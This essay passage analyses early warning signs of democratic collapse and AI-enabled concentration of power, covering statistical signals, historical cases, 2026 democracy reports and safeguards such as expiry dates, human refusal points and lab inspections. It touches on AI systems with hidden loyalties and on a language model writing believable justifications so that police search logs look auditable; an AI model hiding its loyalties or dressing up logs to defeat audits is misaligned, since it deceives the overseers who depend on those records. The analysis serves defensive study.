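Slowing down occurs when conditions change gradually and bring a system close to a tipping point. A large enough shock can push a system into another state while it is still far from any tipping point, so there is no slowing down to detect beforehand. An invasion or a well-hidden coup could end a healthy democracy this way. Carpenter and colleagues point out that signals can also fail when something forces a system across a threshold too quickly. This is a serious problem for anticipating AI-enabled takeovers, which might happen within months, because a useful estimate of autocorrelation may take decades of yearly data.

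Ordinary shocks can occasionally add up to a shift by chance. *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013) concludes that such shifts may be impossible to detect in advance. Boettiger, Ross and Hastings (2013), in *Early warning signals*, report that some systems change abruptly without slowing down first and that others slow down but never change abruptly.

The way researchers choose their cases can make the signals look more reliable than they are. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, simulated animal populations under conditions that never deteriorated. Some populations still died out by chance. Variance and autocorrelation had often risen before the 266 chance collapses they examined, although nothing had been pushing the populations towards a tipping point. A population that drifts far from its usual size and happens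 not to return looks, for a while, like one that is recovering slowly.

They compare this to a mistake that led California's Supreme Court to overturn a conviction in 1968. The prosecution had argued that a random person had less than a one in 12 million chance of matching a description, and the jury took this as proof that the defendant, who matched it, was guilty. But in a large city several innocent people might match. In the same way, finding a signal before most known collapses does not establish that most signals are followed by collapse. Suppose a signal appears before 80% of democratic collapses and in 20% of democracies that are not about to fall. If 1% of democracies fall each year, about 96% of the warnings will be false.

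Short records add to the problem. With *n* yearly observations, the standard error of an estimated autocorrelation is roughly √((1 − *a*²)/*n*). For a true autocorrelation of 0.37 and 30 observations, this is

√((1 − 0.37²)/30) ≈ 0.17.

The estimate could therefore easily fall between about 0.04 and 0.70. If *k* halved from 1 to 0.5, the true autocorrelation would rise to 0.61, still inside that range. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 would take about 345 years of data.

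Even perfect, continuous measurement over the same 30 years would cut the error in the estimate of *k* by less than half, because the estimate improves mainly with the number of times the system is disturbed and recovers. Plankton can respond within days, so a few summers contain many recoveries, but a country that takes a year to settle after a crisis goes through far fewer in a generation.

### Tests on societies

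Few researchers have tested these signals on societies. An unusually long and detailed record comes from Pueblo farming communities in the American Southwest between about AD 500 and 1300. In *Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies*, Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2021) used tree rings to date the timber in ancient buildings and counted how many trees people had felled each year. They assumed that discontent with the social order would show in how people built.

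Building activity collapsed five times, and autocorrelation rose in the decades before four of these collapses. Scheffer and van Nes's team put the probability of such a pattern arising by chance at 0.4%. The signal was absent before the last and most dramatic collapse, when all the remaining farmers left the Four Corners area. The team attributes that departure to outside causes, including a severe drought, which is a plausible explanation but one made after the fact. The team also tested only periods that ended in collapse, so the study provides no false-alarm rate and is open to Boettiger and Hastings' objection about selection.

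*Early Warning Signals of Social Transformation* (Spielmann, Peeples and colleagues, 2016) compares two parts of the same region in the thirteenth century. At Zuni, people moved from scattered houses into large planned towns. At Mesa Verde, tens of thousands of people left for good. Settlement sizes became more varied before both changes, so nobody could have used this signal to predict which society would survive. The size of public buildings, which Spielmann and colleagues used as a measure of religious and political institutions, became more varied only at Mesa Verde. They suggest that stable institutions helped people at Zuni manage the change. This explanation rests on only two cases, so it is a hypothesis worth testing on other societies.

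Modern politics offers even less evidence. *Critical Transitions in Public Opinion* (Chung, Chew and Lai, 2016) looked for slowing down in American presidents' approval ratings. It found this in 1991, a year before what it identifies as a lasting loss of Republican support in California and 17 other states, but not in three comparison periods. Four periods are a very small sample. George H. W. Bush's approval had also soared after the Gulf War and then slid for months, and a long slide can raise autocorrelation by itself unless analysts remove the trend. Donald Trump won in 2016, although the paper's broader voting model had suggested that Republicans could lose if Barack Obama's approval held steady. The model did allow for a close race.

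*Saving Human Lives* (2014) found that treating larger swings in the amount of conflict-related news as a warning sign could improve forecasts of war between states within three months. These swings may have little to do with slow recovery, since journalists write more about a war when they can see it coming. *Critical Transitions in Social Network Activity* (2013) found rising variance and autocorrelation before some anticipated surges in hashtag use, but not before surges set off by outside shocks.

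None of these studies compares democracies that fell with similar ones that survived. Without that comparison, they can't show how often warning signs appear before a democracy falls or how often they are false alarms. Yearly democracy ratings are poorly suited to such a test. Uhlig and colleagues found that countries tend to stay in nearly the same configuration for long periods and then jump, so the ratings have few fluctuations to analyse. Those few may reflect changes in the experts' judgement.

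### What growing entrenchment would look like

Slowing down is a sign that the present state, whether democratic or autocratic, is losing resilience. In a democracy, it might precede a collapse. In an autocracy, it would be an encouraging sign for the opposition, because it would mean the regime was taking longer to recover from each crisis. As an autocracy became locked in, one would instead expect faster recovery from unrest and smaller fluctuations.

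This reversed signal would probably be much weaker. In the cubic model of tipping points, *r* is the advantage that conditions give to whoever is concentrating power, and the recovery rate from small disturbances is 3*x*² − 1. In the table, one unit of model time is one year, and variance is relative to its level at *r* = 0.

| *r* | Dispersed power: recovery rate | Autocorrelation | Variance | Concentrated power: recovery rate | Autocorrelation | Variance |
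|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.14 | 1.0 | 2.00 | 0.14 | 1.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.86 | 0.42 | 2.3 | 2.80 | 0.06 | 0.7 |
| 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.83 | 10.5 | 2.99 | 0.05 | 0.7 |

As *r* rises to 0.38, variance grows about tenfold where power is dispersed but falls by only a third where it is concentrated, even though the push needed to disperse concentrated power rises by two-thirds. With yearly data, detecting that fall in variance reliably would take about a century of observations before the change and another century after it. Detecting the fall in autocorrelation would take about 1,100 years on each side. These figures are illustrative, but the asymmetry has a general cause: recovery stops at a tipping point, whereas moving further away from one may speed recovery only slightly.

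### Why calm is ambiguous

Even if an analyst did detect shrinking fluctuations, several different developments could have produced them.

| Cause of the calm | Variance of visible unrest | Autocorrelation | Is the regime safer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It recovers faster from each shock | Falls | Falls | Usually |
| Shocks become weaker | Falls | Unchanged | Yes, until a large shock arrives |
| Its valley becomes narrower and steeper | Falls | Falls | Possibly not |
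| People hide their opposition | Falls | Unpredictable | Unknown |

*Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching* (Titus and Gelbaum, 2019) describes what happens when the valley narrows. Suppose the ridge is 4.5 standard deviations from the bottom of the valley. If the valley becomes half as wide and the recovery rate doubles, typical fluctuations shrink by about 30%, but the ridge is then only 3.2 standard deviations away. If the fluctuations are normally distributed, those large enough to reach the ridge become about 200 times as common. A government might get into this position by suppressing minor protests very quickly while losing the support it would need to survive a major one.

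A different problem is preference falsification. When people profess loyalty they do not feel, the visible data no longer track what they think. The official results gave the ruling list more than 99% of the vote in every East German parliamentary election from 1950 to 1986, and almost 99% in the local elections of May 1989, so an analysis of those results would have found almost no fluctuation. The Berlin Wall fell six months after the local elections, and in the free election of March 1990 the former ruling party won 16%.

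Kuran, who coined the term "preference falsification", explained why the revolutions of 1989 came as a surprise with an imaginary society of ten people, each of whom will protest once enough others do. One person protests regardless. Two people will each join if they see two protesters, and the others need to see three, four, five, six, seven, eight and ten. Only the first person protests, because nobody else will join a single protester. If one of the two people who needed to see two protesters becomes slightly angrier and needs to see only one, that person joins. There are then two protesters, which is enough for the next person to join, and so on until nine of the ten are protesting. An observer who had seen one protester year after year could not have told from that how close the society was to an uprising.

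Discontent may also build up while a country is quiet. Braha (2023), in *Phase Transitions of Civil Unrest across Countries and Time*, studied records of unrest in 170 countries between 1946 and 2017 and found that most countries alternated between phases of lower and higher unrest. In a model that could explain this pattern, grievances accumulate in one region after another during the calm until a local outbreak can spread across the country. Braha cautions that other mechanisms could produce the same pattern. If the model is right, the danger to a regime may grow during a long calm.

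Measuring opinions instead of unrest could get around the problem. In *Regime change in a model for political opinion dynamics*, Jochim and Bornholdt (2026) simulate a society in which new opinions slowly erode a dominant one until one of them takes over. They calculate the effective number of opinion groups as one divided by the sum of the groups' squared shares. If 40% of people support the official ideology and six other groups have 10% each, the result is about 4.5. This measure gives early warning of a takeover in the simulations, but Jochim and Bornholdt have not tested whether it does so in real societies. In a dictatorship where everyone tells pollsters that they support the official ideology, the measure would equal 1, whatever people really thought.

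A government with good surveillance might learn people's real opinions more accurately than any outside researcher. It could then treat signs of slow recovery as a warning and respond with arrests or concessions. In June 1976, Poland's communist government withdrew a steep rise in food prices after a single day of strikes and riots. The country soon calmed down, mainly because the government had given in. When it raised prices again in 1980, the strikes lasted for weeks and led to Solidarity, an independent trade union that about ten million people joined.

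## Institutional signs that the ways out are closing

In 2025 El Salvador's legislature abolished presidential term limits, so President Nayib Bukele can now seek re-election indefinitely. This removed one way of replacing him, and observers could see that without decades of data or an estimate of autocorrelation. In many countries, laws, court rulings, government contracts and election results are public, so observers can check directly whether each way out is still open.

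### What the 2026 reports found

Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026), an annual report by an American research and advocacy organisation, scores countries from 0 to 100 on political rights and civil liberties. In 2025, scores fell in 54 countries and rose in 35, the twentieth year in a row with more declines than gains. The middle group, which Freedom House calls Partly Free, has changed most. Of the countries in that group in 2005, 19 have become Not Free, while nine have become Free and are still Free. But 76 of the 87 countries that were Free in 2005 have stayed Free throughout.

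*Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) uses V-Dem's expert ratings to count 44 countries that are autocratising and 18 that are democratising. Over ten years, the quality of elections fell in 22 countries and rose in seven, and legislatures' power to check the executive fell in 21 and rose in four. Repression of civil society was getting worse in 68% of autocratising countries, up from 49% in the previous year's report. However, Re: Russia reports that Staffan Lindberg, V-Dem's founding director, observes that autocratisation is now much slower than in the twentieth century and usually ends in less consolidated, less violent regimes.

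Internet controls affect whether people can organise. *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (Vesteinsson, 2026) reports that online freedom declined in 16 of 38 countries in the year to May 2026 and improved in eight. Iran's decline was the steepest. Its government cut off nearly all internet access for 20 days during the January protests, then cut most people off again for about 88 days after American and Israeli strikes began in February. By May, phone companies were selling "Internet Pro" packages at five times the usual price to customers who consented to surveillance. A shutdown normally hurts a ruler's own supporters, who need to trade and communicate. A two-tier internet lets them stay online, so the ruler can keep everyone else offline for longer.

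None of these reports measures how AI affects the ways out of concentrated power. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) comes closer by following six AI systems from conception to current use. They are American licence-plate cameras, British facial-recognition vans, an Amsterdam program for detecting welfare fraud, Israel's Lavender system for selecting targets in Gaza, a police platform in Xinjiang, and facial-recognition payment on the Moscow metro. Amsterdam formally dismantled its program after audits found bias. Lavender is reportedly no longer in use, though nobody has confirmed this. The other four systems are expanding.

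Six systems, of which one was dismantled, are a weak basis for estimating how often governments switch surveillance off. Sania and colleagues could include only systems with enough public documentation, and they looked for features that help repression and left features that restrain it for later work. The dismantled system was the easiest to give up, because it handled welfare applications and performed worse than the method it was meant to replace.

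### A sign for each exit

The table suggests what to watch for each of the main exit routes. The comparisons of countries cover ten years.

| Exit route | Sign that AI is closing it | Where to look | Latest reading | Reassuring reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elections | The ruling party has far better AI than the opposition, and election officials take its orders | Contracts; Nord and colleagues | Elections worse in 22 countries, better in 7; no data on access to AI | An incumbent loses and leaves, as in Malawi in 2025 |
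| Courts | Emergency and surveillance powers never expire, and judges cannot test the AI behind a case | Statutes and court files; Vesteinsson | Kyrgyzstan's government proposed extending a "temporary" internet monopoly | A power lapses on its date, or a government obeys a court that stops a system |
| Elite defection | Leaders use AI to monitor their own ministers, officers and legislators | Contracts and leaks; Nord and colleagues | Legislatures weaker in 21 countries, stronger in 4; no data on monitoring | Ruling-party legislators investigate their leader and keep their seats |
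| Refusal by soldiers and officials | More arrests and attacks go ahead without a person who could refuse | Audits and leaks; Sania and colleagues | No public count; reported 20-second checks on targets in Gaza | Reviewers reject about as many cases as the system gets wrong |
| Mass protest | Surveillance systems only ever expand, and rulers can cheaply cut off the internet | Vesteinsson; Sania and colleagues | One of six systems dismantled; an 88-day shutdown in Iran | Protests force a government out, as in Bulgaria in 2025 |
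| Foreign pressure | Rulers no longer need foreign chips, models or trade, and democracies stop objecting | Trade and aid figures; Freedom House | The United States cancelled most foreign aid programmes in 2025 | Suppliers and allies withdraw support after a stolen election |
| Succession | Term limits vanish, and AI systems answer to a person instead of an office | Constitutions and contracts; Freedom House | El Salvador abolished presidential term limits | A leader leaves on time, and the successor controls every system |

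The largest gaps in the table concern AI. No government publishes the share of its arrests or air strikes that a person could have stopped. A count of human approvals would be misleading, because someone with a quota to meet and only seconds to decide is hardly in a position to refuse. Israel's armed forces said that analysts verified each of Lavender's targets, but investigative reports cited by Sania and colleagues describe analysts spending only 20 seconds on a target, to check that it was male.

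The rate at which reviewers reject a system's recommendations helps show whether they are catching its mistakes. Lavender, an Israeli military targeting system, reportedly misidentified about 10% of the people it flagged, so reviewers who caught every mistake would have rejected at least 10% of its recommendations. If they had rejected only 1%, they would have caught at most a tenth of the mistakes. An auditor who knew both rates could work this out without reading any case files.

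Access to AI is also hard to measure, because having a model is different from being able to use it. Anyone can download models only about three months behind the best. But Cevallos reports in *How Autocrats Weaponize AI* (2025) that activists often wait a year or more for the money and training they need to counter misuse of a new technology. Cevallos works for an organisation that trains activists, so he has an interest in the conclusion, but it is plausible. Courts and opposition parties may face similar delays. A useful measure would be how long these groups take, compared with a government ministry, to complete a realistic task such as checking the voter roll for wrongful deletions.

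### What has preceded backsliding

The signs that deserve the most attention may depend on how free a country already is. In Stanford Social Innovation Review, Jarrett Bell and Sam Greenberg looked at countries that Freedom House rated Free or Partly Free in 2013 and compared those that had dropped into a lower category by 2024 with those that had not. They scored each country's starting point on elections, the rule of law, economic opportunity, open debate and civil society.

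In Free countries, low economic opportunity was the strongest predictor of decline. In Partly Free countries, weak civil society predicted decline, but poor elections did not. The rule of law and open debate mattered in both groups. Poor elections may not have predicted decline because a country's elections can still look sound when its decline begins. Nord and colleagues find that aspiring autocrats often restrict freedom of expression first.

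These results are a reason to watch different things in different countries while still watching elections. Bell and Greenberg stress that correlation does not prove causation. Their sample includes only 23 countries that became less free, split between the two groups and compared on five scores, so chance could have produced some of the differences. They also don't report how many countries with the same weaknesses stayed free, so the rate of false alarms is unknown. And their data come from a period when AI did little of the work of government. If AI pushed down wages in rich democracies, the strongest predictor for Free countries would worsen, but nobody knows whether it would still predict a loss of freedom.

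### False alarms, late alarms and gamed measures

Watching seven signs instead of one makes it more likely that at least one will appear by chance. Suppose each sign has a 10% chance of appearing in a given year in a healthy democracy, and a 60% chance in a country about to lose its ways out. If the signs are independent, the accuracy of a warning depends heavily on how many signs an observer requires before giving it.

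| Signs needed to raise an alarm | Chance of an alarm in a healthy democracy | Chance of an alarm in a country in danger |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 99.8% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 90% |
| 5 | 0.02% | 42% |

Even if an alarm requires three signs, which looks like a good compromise, about three-quarters of alarms would be false if only 1% of democracies are in danger in a given year. The signs are also unlikely to be independent, because a recession or a war can affect several at once and the same experts often rate more than one. Alarms that are false three times out of four can justify an audit or a court case, but hardly a general strike.

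Waiting for more signs also adds to the delay already built into published ratings. The March 2026 V-Dem report covers events up to December 2025. V-Dem classes a country as autocratising only once small yearly declines have added up to a substantial one, and then backdates the start. Its experts reassess elections only in election years, so the American election scores for 2025 describe the 2024 vote. The Democrats' victory in the November 2026 midterms will first affect the ratings in 2027. An AI-enabled takeover that took months could be over before any annual index reflected it.

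Laws and decrees are visible at once, but they can come late in a concentration of power. Before El Salvador's legislature abolished term limits, Bukele's party had replaced senior judges, and he had won a second term in 2024 despite constitutional bans on immediate re-election. The court that might have objected to the change was no longer independent. Contracts for AI systems could be an earlier sign, since a government usually has to buy a system before using it, though security services can keep their purchases secret.

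The economist Charles Goodhart observed in the 1970s that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. The same happens to safeguards. American police who search licence-plate data must record a reason, but Sania and colleagues cite investigations that found reasons too vague to audit. A language model could now write a specific, believable reason for every search, which would make the log look much better without changing what the police did.

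National ratings have a similar problem. Tunisia's apparent recovery came after its president held elections that most parties boycotted. Nord and colleagues call the recovery "technical" because the return of elections was enough to raise the score. Events that are hard to fake, such as a ruler giving up power after losing an election, are better signs than the appointment of an ethics board, which may not require the ruler to give up anything.

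Even a sign of institutional health that is hard to fake, such as an opposition victory, can go out of date. Zambia's opposition won the presidency in 2021, and the country counted as a democracy again by 2022. The new government then attacked the media and civil liberties, and by 2025 Nord and colleagues classed Zambia as an autocracy, though they regard the classification as uncertain because the country is close to the threshold.

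### Why one number is weak evidence

This section uses a table of seven signs rather than a single index of power concentration or a warning clock. An index or clock would attract more attention, but its reading would depend on choices that most readers never see, such as how to weight countries. By V-Dem's average across countries, democracy has fallen back to its 1995 level. When countries are weighted by population, it has fallen back to its 1978 level. Both figures are correct, but the first describes the average country and the second the average person.

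Reclassifying one country can also account for most of the change in a world total. Freedom House's *Global Freedom Declined for 20th Consecutive Year in 2025* (2026) puts the share of people living in Free countries at 21%, down from 46%. India has about 18% of the world's population, so its move from Free to Partly Free in 2020 accounts for most of that fall. Changes in which countries are covered can also distort comparisons between years. Vesteinsson and Baker's *An Uncertain Future for the Global Internet* (2025) found declines in 28 of 72 countries (39%), and a year later the figure was 16 of 38 (42%). But Freedom House had paused coverage of 34 countries in between, so the two shares do not show that the decline is spreading.

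Experts can also disagree about the size of the same event. In 2025 the United States' score on V-Dem's index of liberal democracy fell by 24%. Its Freedom House score fell from 84 to 81, and the country was still rated Free. V-Dem's index gives much more weight to checks on the executive than Freedom House's does, and its rating of Congress's power to check the executive fell from 0.86 to 0.61.

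An average has a deeper flaw as a measure of irreversibility. If an index weights seven exits equally, closing the first lowers it as much as closing the last, although only the last closure could end all chance of recovery. A table can show which exits are left and whether they share a weakness, such as dependence on one AI supplier.

### When a democracy's defenders disagree

Reliable warning signs are of little use if people cannot agree on what they mean. In *Alarm or Caution?*, Somer and McCoy (2026) use the term *regime uncertainty* for doubt about whether a government is only pursuing policies its opponents dislike or is changing the political regime itself. They argue that this doubt divides a democracy's defenders into three camps. *Cautioners* see some violations but no imminent danger, and want to rely on ordinary opposition. *Alarmists* see an imminent threat and favour extraordinary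 measures, such as general strikes or boycotts. *Strategic alarmists* see the same threat but mostly keep to ordinary politics because they doubt the public would follow them.

In 2010, Turkey's government put 26 constitutional amendments to a single referendum vote. Most were uncontroversial reforms, but a few made it easier to fill the judiciary with loyalists. Many democrats voted for the package for its reforms, under the slogan "Insufficient but Yes", while others warned that the changes to the judiciary could do irreversible damage.

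AI systems can be ambiguous in the same way. Moscow introduced facial recognition on its metro as a convenient way to pay. By 2022, according to Sania and colleagues, police had used it to detain 141 people for taking part in protests. Someone who objected to the payment system at the start would have been right about the danger, but would have had little evidence to convince a sceptical passenger.

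Warning too loudly that a way out has closed can also do harm. Even a mistaken warning can come true, because people who believe it stop using that way out. Venezuela's opposition denounced the result of a 2004 referendum on removing Hugo Chávez as fraudulent, then struggled to get its supporters to vote in local elections that year. Its boycott of the 2005 legislative elections helped Chávez's party take complete control of the legislature.

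Somer and McCoy think that agreeing on how to read the threat may matter more than reading it correctly. That is probably right about winning elections, but a shared reading can still be wrong, as complacent majorities have found. Parties, judges and civic groups could reduce this problem by agreeing, before anyone knows which party will be in power, which events would require a joint response. Because a government could stop just short of each agreed line, the agreement would have to leave some room for judgement.

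Somer and McCoy count 25 countries that have gone through gradual backsliding since 1990. Only four regained their original level of democracy, and only Sri Lanka has kept it for more than five years. Croissant and Lott's results are much more hopeful, with 43% of recent episodes leading to a turnaround. The results differ mainly because the definitions do. Somer and McCoy require a decline of at least five years and exclude very fast ones. Somer and McCoy count Poland as recovered, whereas Nord and colleagues put it below its 2015 level. Both pairs of researchers would agree that recovery is uncertain enough to make prevention worthwhile.

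### Measures that keep exits open

With an **expiry date**, a surveillance power or an AI contract ends unless somebody renews it, so opponents do not need a majority to repeal it. The benefit depends on how often renewal fails. If a legislature has a 10% chance of refusing each year, a power has a 35% chance of lasting ten years. If the chance of refusal is 1%, the power has a 90% chance of lasting that long. An expiry date can be weak by itself. In July 2025, Kyrgyzstan's president gave a state company a one-year monopoly on international internet traffic, which makes surveillance and censorship easier, and the authorities proposed an extension when the year was up. Requiring opposition votes for renewal would make extensions harder to get, but it would also let a minority shut down a useful and lawful system.

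An expiry date also needs a practical way to switch the system off. Sania and colleagues recommend setting minimum standards before a trial begins, which makes it easier for officials to abandon a system that fails, as Amsterdam did. But accuracy standards alone would not rule out a system that accurately identifies dissidents, so the standards also have to cover who may use a system and for what purpose. Those are political choices that a determined government can reverse.

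**Divided access to AI** would help courts, legislatures, election officials and opposition parties keep up with the executive. Each would need its own budget, trained staff and models from more than one supplier. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes a broader system of checks and balances among people, states, companies and AI systems themselves. It acknowledges that this system presupposes a liberal democracy able to distribute power, so the system is better suited to preventing entrenchment than to undoing it. Wider access also adds risk, because each additional holder of a powerful model could misuse it or have it stolen, and one of them might be planning a coup.

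**Human refusal points** would require a named person to approve each arrest, detention or attack, with enough time and information to say no and legal protection for doing so. Auditors could mix invented cases into the queue to see whether reviewers catch them. This would slow down police and soldiers, and an army might fear losing to a rival whose weapons did not need human approval. Refusal points also don't guarantee that anyone will refuse. In January 2026, Iran's government found enough people willing to shoot. But they keep it possible for soldiers to change sides, as many have in past uprisings.

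**Links to the outside world** keep both protest and foreign pressure possible. Vesteinsson calls for more investment in tools that get around censorship. Governments increasingly try to block these tools, and TechRadar's *From age verification to weakening encryption* cites a finding that authorities in 21 of 72 countries have tried. Rulers can use foreign support to portray their opponents as agents of another state, and that support can end when a donor's government changes, as American aid did in 2025.

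**Outside inspection** could reveal whether an AI system has a hidden loyalty, or whether its developer is keeping a much stronger model for itself. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, would have access much like that of Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. OpenAI followed in November with agreements to embed METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. They can publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI may remove confidential information and ask for delays.

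These assessors can see far more than outsiders who test a finished product, but they need the companies' invitation. A company that was planning to seize power, or taking orders from a government that was, could end the arrangement when it mattered most. Assessors may also soften their criticism to keep their access, and each extra person inside a laboratory adds a risk of leaks. A legal right of entry would remove the need for an invitation, but it would not help much if the government enforcing it was also misusing the AI. Neither company's arrangement lets assessors see how police forces and armies use the models they buy.
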